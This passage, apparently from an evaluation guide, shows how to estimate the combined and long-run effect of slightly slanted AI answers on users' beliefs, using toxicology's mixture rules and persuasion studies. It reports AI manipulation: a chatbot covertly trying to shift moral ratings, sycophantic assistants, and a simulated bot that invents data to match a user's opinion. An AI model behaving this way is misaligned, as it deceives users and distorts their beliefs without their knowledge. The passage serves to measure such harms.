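The interval for autocomplete is an estimate that assumes three groups of equal size. The rows don't form a ranking, because the comparison groups and the amount of AI text people read both differ. But a session with biased autocomplete moved people about as far as a nine-minute argument did, though on a different topic, which suggests that the effect of overt persuasion is not an upper limit for subtler nudges.

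Converting shifts to SD can be misleading. A shift of two or three points in support for a presidential candidate would be about 0.1 SD if the SD were 25 points. If most people were near 0 or 100 on the scale, the SD might be 40 points, and the same shift would be only about 0.06 SD.

A search summary that moves people by 0.26 SD has 26 times the effect of the nudge in the running example. An evaluator who has scored real answers for tilt could scale the 0.26 SD down in proportion. If a wholly one-sided summary scores 1 and the average leaning answer scores 0.04, that answer would move people by about 0.01 SD. This assumes that the effect is proportional to tilt, which none of these experiments tested at such low levels.

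Testing small tilts directly is possible but takes many participants. With accurate baseline measures, detecting a shift of 0.01 SD takes about 113,000 people split between two groups. If each person instead answered 20 unrelated questions, with tilted help on a random half of them, about 5,650 people would provide as many comparisons. More people would be needed if a person's changes on different questions were correlated, and participants might notice the pattern.

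### Why potency varies between topics and users

People change their minds less about things they already know well. That probably explains why AI moved support for Harris or Trump by 2 or 3 points, but moved opinion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by at least 10, according to Vargiu and Nai. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found a smaller difference between two policy issues. Conversations with AI raised the share of people taking the AI's side by 20 percentage points on college tuition for illegal immigrants and by 14 on the minimum wage.

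In the same study, telling the models to rely on information barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's effect but cut GPT-4.1's from 17 points to 13. An effect measured with one model may therefore not hold for another, even on the same topic.

The strength of a person's existing opinion also matters. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, people whose first rating was within 25 points of the middle moved further than those who started nearer the ends. Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits changed attitudes more among people less familiar with the issue, but summaries stressing harms did not show this pattern. In the election experiment, people who already supported the AI's candidate had less room to move and had probably heard the arguments before, so the larger effect on opponents is not necessarily an exception.

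Trust had a similarly uneven effect. The benefit summaries moved attitudes more among people who trusted AI. The harm summaries did not, but they moved policy support more among those people. Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed the effect of sycophancy and concluded that anyone could be susceptible, but their study was too small to establish that everyone is equally susceptible. If a trait split the 800 participants in half, the effects in the two halves would have to differ by about 0.45 points, nearly half of the overall effect, to be significant.

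These differences affect the prediction if the people who receive the most nudges are also unusually easy or hard to move. Suppose half the users get one leaning answer a week and half get three. The average is still two, and if every answer moves its reader 0.01 SD, the average weekly effect is 0.02 SD. If the heavy users trust the assistant more, so that each answer moves them 0.015 SD and the others 0.005 SD, the average effect rises to 0.025 SD. If the heavy users are instead tenants' organisers with firm opinions, so that each answer moves them 0.005 SD and the others 0.015 SD, it falls to 0.015 SD. Multiplying average exposure by average potency gives 0.02 SD in all three cases, so a potency experiment should also record how often its participants use AI.

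### Why published effects are probably too large

Journals and researchers tend to favour significant results, and a small study can get one only if its estimate happens to be large. Suppose a nudge really moves people 0.05 SD, and many teams test it with 400 people in each group. An estimate has to reach about 0.14 SD to be significant. If only significant results in the expected direction are published, every published estimate will be at least about 0.14 SD, nearly three times the true effect.

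*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* cites a review by Gandhi and colleagues that estimates how much publication bias inflates effects in psychology. The median published effects are correlations of 0.13 to 0.19, but without publication bias they might be no larger than 0.10. If research on AI nudges were inflated to the same degree, the search-summary effect of 0.26 SD would be between 0.14 and 0.20 SD.

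Evidence of such bias in research on AI persuasion is mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. One test suggested that the less precise studies gave systematically different results (*p* = 0.018), but a method that looks for gaps left by unpublished results found none. Twelve estimates are too few for either check to be conclusive, and the studies did not compare tilted answers with even-handed ones.

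Publication bias is less of a concern for the autocomplete and search-summary experiments than for most, because they were large and preregistered. But preregistration doesn't correct for the choice of treatment. Researchers with a limited budget have good reason to test a heavily slanted assistant, since a slight slant would probably produce no significant result. Evaluators who apply the experiments' figures to an ordinary assistant should therefore adjust first for its weaker slant, which could reduce the estimate far more than any correction for publication bias.

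## Predicting combined effects with the rules used for chemical mixtures

An evaluator who has estimated exposure and potency can multiply them to predict the combined effect. If one slanted answer shifts a reader's belief by 0.01 SD, eight should shift it by 0.08 SD. This assumes that each answer has the same effect regardless of what the others contained. Toxicologists faced the same problem with chemical mixtures and found that adding the individual effects can greatly underestimate the combined effect.

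### Eight chemicals below their no-effect levels

In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A (an ingredient of some plastics), parabens (preservatives in cosmetics) and genistein (a compound in soya). The researchers used a yeast that carries the human oestrogen receptor. When a chemical activates the receptor, the yeast makes an enzyme that changes the colour of the liquid around it, so the colour shows how strong the effect is.

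The researchers first tested each chemical alone. They then mixed all eight in amounts based on their potency, with more of the weak ones and less of the strong ones, so that none would dominate. Each was below its no-observed-effect level and below the concentration estimated to cause 1% of the maximum response. Eight such effects add up to less than 8%, but with every chemical at half its no-observed-effect level, the mixture produced up to 40% of the maximum response.

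Silva and colleagues compared four ways to predict a mixture's effect before measuring it. Predictions from concentration addition, and from a shortcut based on it, matched the measurements very well. Independent action and plain addition both greatly underestimated the effect.

Yeast has no gut or liver to break chemicals down, so the result might not have held in animals. Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*, tested the same idea in fathead minnows. They exposed the fish to five oestrogenic chemicals for two weeks, then measured an egg-yolk protein that males hardly produce unless a chemical imitates oestrogen in their bodies. Each chemical was at about a fifth of the concentration that causes half the maximum response. No chemical had a significant effect alone at that concentration, but the five together produced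 more than half the maximum response, in line with concentration addition.

The curves that Brian and colleagues fitted to the separate chemicals imply that each alone would have had an effect of 0.3% to 8% at those doses. Independent action would have predicted a combined effect of about 20%, less than half the effect observed.

### A no-observed-effect level is a limit of detection

A no-observed-effect level is the highest tested dose at which a study found no statistically significant effect. It depends on the study as much as on the chemical, because a study with fewer animals or noisier measurements will miss larger effects and report a higher level. The minnow experiment had about four male fish in each group, which helps explain why it did not detect an effect of a few per cent.

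Repeating a test can also change which doses appear to have no effect. The rat experiments in *Synergistic Disruption of External Male Sex Organ Development* (2009) included finasteride, a prostate drug, at a dose that earlier work had found to have no effect on one sign of disrupted male development. In the 2009 experiments, the same dose had a significant effect on that sign.

In *Mixture effects at very low doses with combinations of anti-androgenic pesticides*, Orton, Ermler and colleagues (2014) used human cells to test 30 chemicals that block male hormones. The cells could reliably show only a change of 10% or more, so the researchers estimated the dose of each chemical that causes a 1% effect by fitting a curve to stronger doses and extending it downwards. The mixture reached a 10% effect when each chemical was at about a sixth of its estimated 1% dose.

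Neither rule predicted that mixture's effect exactly, but concentration addition came much closer. The total concentration needed for a 10% effect was 27 micromoles per litre, while concentration addition predicted 15 and independent action predicted 109. The researchers say in their summary that concentration addition slightly underestimated the effect, but by these figures it overestimated it, because it predicted that a lower concentration would be enough.

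An AI answer that shows no significant effect on 2,000 readers has the same status as a chemical below its no-observed-effect level.

### Two rules for predicting a mixture

*Concentration addition* treats chemicals as dilutions of one another. Suppose 10 units of chemical A cause a 20% effect, and chemical B is half as strong, so that 20 units of it do the same. Replacing 5 units of A with 10 units of B should then change nothing. The mixture contains half the dose of A that would cause a 20% effect and half the dose of B that would, and the two halves add up to one. In general,

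Σ *cᵢ* / EC*xᵢ* = 1

Here *cᵢ* is the concentration of chemical *i* in the mixture, and EC*xᵢ* is the concentration at which chemical *i* alone would cause an effect of size *x*. The symbol Σ means we add the fractions for all the chemicals. The predicted effect is the value of *x* that makes the total 1.

*Independent action* treats chemicals as separate chances of the same outcome. If one chemical leaves 90% of fish unharmed, and another works by a different route and leaves 80% unharmed, then 72% escape both and 28% do not. In general,

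*E* = 1 − Π(1 − *Eᵢ*)

*E* is the combined effect as a fraction between 0 and 1, *Eᵢ* is the effect of chemical *i* alone, and Π means we multiply the terms.

Now take eight parts, each with a 1% effect. Independent action gives 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. Concentration addition can't give an answer until we know how the effect rises with the dose. A common formula for that is the Hill equation,

*E* / (1 − *E*) = (*c* / EC50)*ʰ*

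where EC50 is the concentration that causes half the maximum effect and *h* is the *Hill slope*, which describes how steeply the effect rises. If all eight parts have the same curve, together they act like one part at eight times the dose, which multiplies the left side of the equation by 8*ʰ*. For a 1% effect the left side is 1/99. With a slope of 1 it becomes 8/99, and the effect is 8/107, or about 7.5%. With a slope of 2 it becomes 64/99, and the effect is 64/163, or about 39%.

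| Hill slope | One part alone | Eight parts, concentration addition | Eight parts, independent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 1% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 1% | 39% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 1% | 84% | 7.7% |

Whether small doses matter together depends on the shape of the curve. With a slope of 1, small effects are nearly proportional to dose, so the two rules and plain addition all give about 8%. With a slope of 2, doubling a small dose roughly quadruples its effect. Testing one part at one dose gives 1% in every row, so an evaluator can't use that result to determine which row applies.

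Either kind of curve is plausible for beliefs. People might ignore scattered hints until several point the same way, which would make the curve steep. Or the first argument might have most of the effect because the rest mostly repeat it, which would make the curve flat.

### Potency factors and the hazard index

The shortcut that Silva and colleagues tested converts every chemical into an equivalent dose of one reference chemical. A *relative potency factor* is the reference chemical's effective dose divided by the other chemical's. For the minnows, the reference can be oestradiol, the natural hormone, which causes half the maximum response at 25 nanograms per litre. Nonylphenol is 280 times weaker, so its factor is 1/280, and the 1,400 nanograms per litre in the mixture count as 5 nanograms per litre of oestradiol. Octylphenol, bisphenol A and oestradiol contribute 5 each. Ethinylestradiol,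 a contraceptive hormone about 28 times stronger than oestradiol, adds roughly 3. The total is about 23, close to the 25 needed for half the maximum response.

The same method works for AI nudges. If the standard nudge is a leaning answer that moves a reader 0.01 SD, a slanted autocomplete suggestion that moves her 0.02 SD has a factor of 2. A user who receives two of these answers and five of these suggestions in a week has received the equivalent of 12 standard nudges.

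A single factor works at every dose only if the dose-response curves have the same shape, and the minnow curves did not. By the fitted curves, nonylphenol had an effect of about 0.3% at a fifth of its median effective dose, while oestradiol had an effect of about 5% at a fifth of its own. A factor measured at the midpoint therefore overstates nonylphenol's strength at low doses. A factor from an experiment with a heavily slanted writing assistant could be just as misleading when applied to a slightly slanted one.

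The *hazard index* requires less information. It divides each exposure by the level judged acceptable for it and adds up the results:

hazard index = Σ (exposureᵢ / acceptable levelᵢ)

Suppose an evaluator sets weekly limits of ten leaning answers, four slanted search summaries and two sessions with a slanted writing assistant, each acceptable if it is the only exposure. A user who gets four answers, two summaries and one session in a week has an index of 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.4. Each exposure is within its limit, but the total is above 1, so the combination needs a closer look.

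An index of 1.4 does not mean 40% more harm, or a shift of any particular size. The index is also only as reliable as the limits used to calculate it. Toxicologists often set an acceptable level by dividing a no-observed-effect level by a safety factor, so a small, insensitive study can make the limit too high and the index too low.

In *The Assessment of Joint Endocrine Effects of Multi-Component Mixtures*, Kortenkamp, Ermler and colleagues (2010) tested over 50 mixtures of up to 31 chemicals. When they mixed chemicals in the proportions found in human tissue, a few chemicals explained most of the combined effect. If AI nudges behave similarly, an evaluator who can't measure every kind of nudge could start with the few kinds that have the highest exposure multiplied by potency.

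### Where persuasion departs from chemistry

Both rules need a shared outcome scale, such as support for a rent cap. The earlier recommendation to group nudges by outcome instead of mechanism fits this requirement. But a factor measured on one scale may not apply to another. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, giving people information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for raising support but the worst for getting signatures.

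The scale also needs a maximum. Brian and colleagues set 100% by giving some fish a dose of ethinylestradiol known to cause the maximum response. Nobody knows the maximum shift in opinion about rents, but the shift in a group that talks to an openly persuasive AI could serve as a rough substitute. Independent action fits more naturally when the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether someone signs a letter.

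Independent action assumes that being swayed by one nudge doesn't change a user's chance of being swayed by another. Suppose instead that a tenth of users accept whatever the assistant tells them and the rest ignore it. Each of eight nudges would move the same 10% of users, so all eight together would also move 10%, while independent action would predict 57%.

*A known response curve* is the requirement that persuasion research is furthest from meeting. The best clue comes from the contest between AI and expert persuaders, in which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across 13 groups, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, which explained 89% of the differences between groups. An AI limited to human speed and message length made about 12 claims per conversation and moved people about 10 points. Without those limits, it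 made about 37 claims and moved people 4.2 points further. The first 12 claims therefore averaged about 0.8 points each, and the next 25 averaged less than 0.2.

This looks like a flattening curve, but the limits changed the length and speed of the messages along with the number of claims. Earlier work by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues has a similar problem. They assigned prompts at random and found that those producing more claims persuaded more, but a prompt can also change other features of a message. Twelve claims is already a large dose, so neither study shows the shape of the curve at small doses.

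Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't separate. Each claim might add a little. More claims might raise the chance that a person comes across the one argument that convinces them, which is independent action. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which has no equivalent in how chemicals work.

Concentration addition also assumes that all components act in the same direction. If an answer pushes readers away from the cap, no dose of it will raise support by *x*, so its EC*x* does not exist. In a milder toxicological case, Kortenkamp and colleagues found three chemicals that had no oestrogenic effect alone but weakened the effect of mixtures containing them. *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays* (Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2012) discusses small deviations of this kind.

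Subtracting the answers against the cap from those in favour is a reasonable first attempt, provided the evaluator checks that the two kinds are equally strong, which they may not be. *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* (Nordmo and Selart, 2015) reports experiments with 198 students in which extra claims helped to persuade people that a fish-farming company was good, but made no significant difference in persuading them that it was bad.

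Sycophancy pushes people on opposite sides of an issue in opposite directions. Its average potency can therefore be zero, and either rule could then predict that a thousand sycophantic answers have no effect. To avoid this, the evaluator has to make a separate prediction for each side.

Researchers control the dose a minnow receives, but users choose their own by deciding how many questions to ask. People with strong opinions may ask more questions, so someone who fits a response curve to usage logs could mistake heavy use for the cause of those opinions when it is a result of them. The solution is to let users ask as many questions as they like and randomise whether each answer is tilted or neutral.

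Finally, unlike a chemical receptor, a person can become suspicious of persuasion and resist it. In the quiz-like experiment in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a language model became less persuasive as the questions went on, and people who had resisted a deceptive model once were less likely to follow it later. Nordmo and Selart describe earlier work in which three claims from a source with an obvious motive persuaded people better than two or four. The fourth claim made people suspicious, unless a mental task kept them too busy to object.

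### Experiments that vary the number of messages

The most direct evidence comes from a group that has long studied biased online platforms. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, gave 1,488 undecided American voters biased material on a simulated search engine, social media feed or voice assistant. Some people went through three rounds and reported their voting preference after each. Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025), in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, then had people use all three platforms in random order to learn about two Australian politicians they barely knew.

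Both papers report the percentage increase in votes for the favoured candidate. If each candidate starts with half the votes, that figure can't exceed 100%, which it reaches when all the other candidate's voters switch. It can therefore stand in for *E* when the results are compared with the two rules. The predictions in this table treat every round as an equal dose.

| Platform | One exposure | Three exposures, measured | Independent action | Concentration addition, slope 1 |
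|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 14% | 23% | 37% | 33% |
| Social media feed | 50% | 69% | 87% | 75% |
| Voice assistant | 72% | 99% | 98% | 89% |
| One of each | 42% | 67% | 81% | 69% |

In every row, the second exposure added less than the first, and the third less than the second, although Epstein and colleagues call the effects additive. Neither rule fits all four rows. Independent action predicts the combined effect well for the voice assistant, and concentration addition does so for the three platforms together. The search engine's combined effect was smaller than either rule predicts, perhaps because two-thirds of the results in the third round had already appeared in earlier rounds.

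Suspicion grew with repetition but didn't cancel the effect. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, one biased answer from the voice assistant shifted votes by 43.8% and six shifted them by 65.8%, while the share of people who suspected bias rose from 4.9% to 40.7%. These experiments gave large doses to people selected because they were undecided, so they provide little evidence about weak nudges on a familiar question. The researchers also did not preregister the repeated-exposure experiments.

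Messages can also undermine each other. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) showed people one strong argument for a public project, three weak ones, or all four. For the renovation of a cultural centre, support on a five-point scale averaged 3.88 after the strong argument alone and 4.22 after all four. For a railway line, adding the weak arguments reduced support from 3.75 to 3.47. Obermaier and Koch suspect that the outcome depends on how much the arguments differ in strength, since people saw a bigger gap in the railway case. In a later experiment, moderately strong arguments increased support, while weak ones reduced it.

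The railway result is a serious problem for applying the chemical rules to nudges. When all the parts of a mixture push in the same direction, both rules predict that the mixture will have at least as large an effect as its strongest part. But people sometimes seem to average arguments instead of adding them, and adding a weaker argument lowers an average. An assistant that makes one good point about rents and three weak ones could therefore change readers' beliefs less than one that makes only the good point.

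Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' petition experiment also tested a mixture. Seven strategies each raised signing by 16.2 to 21.2 percentage points when used alone, and an AI free to combine all seven raised it by 23.7, which is 2.5 points more than the best single strategy. The combined strategies had to share a conversation of about seven minutes, so each got only part of the time. If they were dilutions of one another, splitting the time among them would make no difference. The small advantage might come from the AI's freedom to choose what suited each person.

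The influence of a message may also depend on who delivers it, whereas a chemical has the same effect whichever factory made it. According to *Is Two Better than One?* (2019), the psychologists Harkins and Petty found that when arguments came from three speakers rather than one, three strong arguments persuaded people more and three weak arguments persuaded them less. Two assistants that lean the same way might together influence users more than one assistant giving the same answers.

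Most of these results suggest saturation, with an occasional reversal, and none shows the acceleration seen in the yeast experiment. This is weaker evidence against a steep curve than it seems, because even a curve with a slope of 2 flattens at large doses, and almost all these experiments began with a dose that was already large.

### A matching test for AI nudges

The equivalent of the yeast experiment would use nudges too weak to detect alone. An evaluator could write eight answers to questions about the rent cap, each on a different point, and prepare a neutral and a slightly tilted version of each, equal in length. Every participant would rate the cap, read all eight answers in one sitting and rate it again. The evaluator would randomly assign each participant to read eight neutral answers, one tilted and seven neutral, four of each, or eight tilted.

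Suppose each tilted answer moves people 0.01 SD and the largest possible shift is 1 SD, so that each nudge has a 1% effect. The predictions for all eight are then:

| Rule | Combined shift |
|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.08 SD |
| Independent action | 0.077 SD |
| Concentration addition, slope 0.5 | 0.028 SD |
| Concentration addition, slope 1 | 0.075 SD |
| Concentration addition, slope 2 | 0.39 SD |

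Knowing whether the shift is near 0.03, 0.08 or 0.39 SD is much more important than separating 0.075 from 0.08, which no affordable experiment could do. If earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.8, an experiment with about 880 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.08 SD. Distinguishing that shift from one of 0.03 SD would take around 2,300 people per group.

Detecting a single nudge takes tens of thousands of people, and without a good estimate of each nudge's potency there is no prediction to test. Toxicologists avoid this problem by measuring stronger doses and extending the curve downwards, as Orton and colleagues did. An evaluator could test more heavily tilted versions of each answer, fit a curve, and publish the predictions before testing the group that reads all eight. However, the curve could change shape below the lowest tilt tested. The group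 with four tilted answers provides a partial check, because it should move half as far as the group with eight under plain addition, but only about a third as far under a slope of 2.

Two more groups would be worth paying for. One would read a single answer with eight times the tilt and seven neutral ones, to test directly whether different nudges act as dilutions of one another. The other would read the eight tilted answers under the names of two different assistants. Asking all participants at the end whether anything seemed slanted would show whether they had noticed the combined nudges.

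No published experiment of this kind has been found. The three-platform study by Epstein and colleagues is the closest, but each of its exposures had a large effect alone, and the researchers did not compare the combined effect with a prediction from the mixture rules. A dose-response trial of relationship-seeking AI, described later, varied the strength of only one behaviour.

In the meantime, addition is a defensible default for a few weak nudges that push the same way, as long as the evaluator also reports the estimates from a flatter and a steeper curve. For eight nudges, those estimates range from about 0.03 to 0.39 SD, which is wide enough to change most decisions. These estimates also apply only to nudges that arrive together. The assistant in the running example takes four weeks to deliver eight leaning answers, and by then half the effect of the first has faded.

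## Allowing for fading, habituation and feedback over time

The effects of nudges fade, so predicting how users' beliefs will drift over a month or a year requires a rule for combining what is left of old effects with new ones.

### The simplest model of accumulation

Let *xₜ* be the shift in a user's belief after *t* weeks. The simplest rule is

*xₜ₊₁* = *ρxₜ* + *δ*

where *δ* is the shift that one week's answers add, and *ρ* is the share of the earlier shift that survives the week. If half survives four weeks, *ρ* is the fourth root of 0.5, or 0.84. With *δ* at 0.02 SD, the shift is 0.02 SD after one week, 0.037 after two, 0.051 after three and 0.094 after eight.

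The shift stops growing when the amount that fades each week equals the amount added by that week's answers. This happens at *δ* / (1 − *ρ*) = 0.02 / 0.159, or about 0.13 SD. The figure in earlier sections is 0.12 SD because the two weekly answers there are spaced half a week apart instead of treated as one dose. Without fading, the shift would be 52 × 0.02 = 1.04 SD after a year, or 26 points on a 0–100 scale instead of three.

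| Half-life | *ρ* | After 8 weeks | After a year | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.30 | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD |
| 10 days | 0.62 | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 4 weeks | 0.84 | 0.09 SD | 0.13 SD | 0.13 SD |
| 15 weeks | 0.95 | 0.14 SD | 0.40 SD | 0.44 SD |
| 1 year | 0.99 | 0.15 SD | 0.76 SD | 1.5 SD |
| No fading | 1 | 0.16 SD | 1.04 SD | never |

The half-life affects this calculation more than any other input, but it is hard to estimate from a short study. The last three rows differ by more than 0.6 SD after a year but by only 0.02 SD after eight weeks, when telling them apart would take more than ten thousand people per group. A more efficient way to estimate the half-life is to stop the leaning answers and measure how fast the shift disappears.

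### How fast persuasion fades

Political advertising is the best-studied case of repeated mass persuasion, and its effects fade fast. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) matched surveys of voters with records of which advertisements had aired in their area. In the 2000 US presidential election, an advertisement's effect had a half-life of about four days. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, the half-life was one or two days, and no lasting effect was detected. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with about $2 million of advertising for a governor seeking re-election, which randomised when and how heavily the advertisements ran in different areas. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, the effect of the television advertisements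 had disappeared within a week of the campaign ending.

Effects in survey experiments last longer. Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* found that, on average across 18 experiments, about half the original effect remained after ten days. The effects of new information lasted longer than those of framing, which only makes some considerations more prominent. If AI answers work the same way, the effect of a tilt will have a longer half-life when it comes from citing an unfamiliar study than when it comes from the choice of adjectives.

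Single experiments can give very different estimates of how much an effect fades. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed people articles or clips from partisan news channels about breaking up large technology companies, and asked a week later how many companies they would break up. The effect of a left-leaning clip had halved, and the effect of a right-leaning article had almost vanished. The effect of a left-leaning article appeared to have grown, but this was probably noise.

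The effects of conversations with AI have lasted longer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month, which implies a half-life of three to three and a half weeks. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people again after a median of ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations to charity was undetectable after four and a half months.

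These two results don't fit a single half-life. A half-life of three weeks would leave less than 0.01% of the effect after ten months, while 14% at ten months implies a half-life of about 15 weeks. The issues, models and participants differed, but the most likely explanation is that most of an effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern in the presidential race, where some of the effect lasted at least six weeks. About half of the advertising effect remaining on election day came from the final week's advertisements, and the other half came from those shown in the previous five weeks.

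Even a small permanent part of each answer's effect changes the predicted drift after a year. Suppose 85% of the effect fades with a half-life of four weeks and 15% never fades. The drift after eight weeks would be 0.10 SD instead of 0.09, a difference too small for any affordable trial to detect. After a year it would be 0.26 SD, twice what the simple model predicts, and it would keep rising by about 0.16 SD a year.

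The 15% comes from long, openly persuasive conversations, and less of an ordinary nudge's effect may last. Hill and colleagues explain the two rates of fading by how people process a message. People who weigh a message as they read it adjust their overall opinion and keep the new one after they forget the message. Others form an opinion only when asked, from whatever comes to mind, so the effect lasts only as long as they remember the message. In one experiment they describe, opinions about urban growth mostly reverted within 21 days, except among the few people who most enjoyed thinking hard. Someone who asks an AI for help with a letter to her landlord is probably not weighing the case for a rent cap, so a nudge on that subject may fade faster.

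A steady lean can still do harm even if the effect of each message fades. Hill and colleagues point out that a continuous flow of messages can sustain short-lived effects. If the effects had a half-life of four days, the running example's users would stay 0.03 SD from their original view for as long as they kept using the assistant.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports that a chatbot's influence on moral ratings had not faded after two weeks. Fifty-three people rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of these conversations the chatbot covertly tried to change the rating, and in the other four it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Among the 47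 people who returned two weeks later, the average of the ratings it had tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. For the 26 people with ratings it had tried to raise, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67.

The chatbot's effect is hard to separate from regression to the mean, because the chatbot pushed ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up, the directions in which they would tend to move anyway. The control ratings stayed level on average, but that average combined high and low ratings, so movements in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

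The researchers answered this objection by splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly over the few minutes of a conversation, while the ratings the chatbot targeted did. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, although people can remember a number they gave five minutes earlier, which would hide some regression.

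The evidence is weaker for the two weeks after the conversation. High control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not. The researchers conclude that persuasion lasted. But the chatbot's effect is the gap between the two sets of ratings, and that gap may have been shrinking as the control ratings fell. The researchers tested the changes during the conversation and over the following two weeks separately, but the useful comparison is between the first rating and the last. They also describe the effect as growing stronger, although the further change after the conversation was not significant. The control conversations were unrelated to the acts, so the study can't rule out that five minutes of thinking about an act moderated people's ratings without any persuasion from the chatbot.

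Two other studies found effects after two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), chatbots programmed to favour one style of moral reasoning shifted people towards it. Two weeks later, the shift towards following moral rules had partly faded, while the shift towards judging acts by their consequences showed no significant change. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people, some of whom had a reflective conversation with AI while the rest served as controls. Willingness to accept that one might be wrong rose by 0.187 points more in the AI group, and the difference was the same 14 days later. The margin of error on the change between the two surveys was 0.09 points, so as much as half the effect could have faded. With the running example's half-life, 29% would have faded in that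 time, which a study of this size could easily have missed.

### Repetition and habituation

The simple model also assumes that the fiftieth week's answers add as much as the first week's, which is probably wrong if they all make the same claim. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before (the *illusory truth effect*). The second encounter usually adds the most and each later one adds less, so belief rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of encounters. Going from one encounter to two therefore adds about as much as going from eight to sixteen.

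Suppose all 104 of the leaning answers in a year repeat one claim. If the first adds 0.01 SD and each doubling of the number adds another 0.01 SD, the total would be about 0.08 SD even if nothing faded, compared with 1.04 SD if every answer added 0.01 SD. An assistant that finds a new point in favour of the cap each week may therefore move people much further than one that repeats itself, so an evaluator should count distinct claims as well as answers. Repetition may also slow fading. Hill and colleagues list it among the methods that early laboratory studies used, often successfully, to make a change of opinion last.

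*Habituation* is a weakening response to something that keeps happening and so loses its novelty. To include it, the evaluator lets *δ* shrink over time. If each week's answers have 5% less effect than the previous week's, the drift in the running example peaks at 0.08 SD around the tenth week and falls to 0.01 SD by the end of the year. An evaluator who surveyed people only at the start and end of the year would conclude that the assistant had almost no effect.

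There is little direct evidence on habituation to AI nudges. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) followed 31 people for four weeks and found that personalised AI feedback on exercise sustained their performance, but that their improvement levelled off after two weeks. Fitness has physical limits that beliefs don't, so this is only a loose guide, and the longer chatbot trials in the next section are a better one. Baum and colleagues tried to compare the effect of one dose of partisan news with that of two doses a week apart. For the right-leaning channel, the 95% interval for the effect of two doses ran from about −5 to +5.7 times the effect of one. They calculated that even if the second dose worked as well as the first, a simplified version of the experiment would need about 12,000 people.

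### When each answer depends on what the user now believes

A lean adds the same *δ* whatever the user thinks, but a sycophantic assistant responds to her opinion. Suppose each week's answers add the usual 0.02 SD plus a fraction *k* of the shift so far:

*xₜ₊₁* = (*ρ* + *k*)*xₜ* + *δ*

With *k* at 0.08, the drift levels off at 0.25 SD, twice as high as without feedback. With *k* at 0.16 or more, feedback replaces at least as much as fades, and the drift grows until it reaches a limit outside the formula, such as the end of the scale. A slightly higher *k* could therefore make an assistant's long-run effect very different. *k* can also be negative. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chats drew people with opposing leanings together, and an assistant that did this every week would keep the drift below 0.13 SD.

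Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a much stronger form of feedback in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In *delusional spiralling*, long conversations with a chatbot leave a user dangerously confident in an outlandish belief. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300. To test whether spiralling requires bad reasoning, the researchers model the user as an *ideal Bayesian*, someone who changes her confidence exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source.

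The question has two possible answers, for instance that vaccines are safe (true in the simulation) or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two data points, which stand for the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true answer and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one.
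3. The bot reports one data point. When impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. When sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
4. The user updates her confidence, on the assumption that the bot is always impartial.

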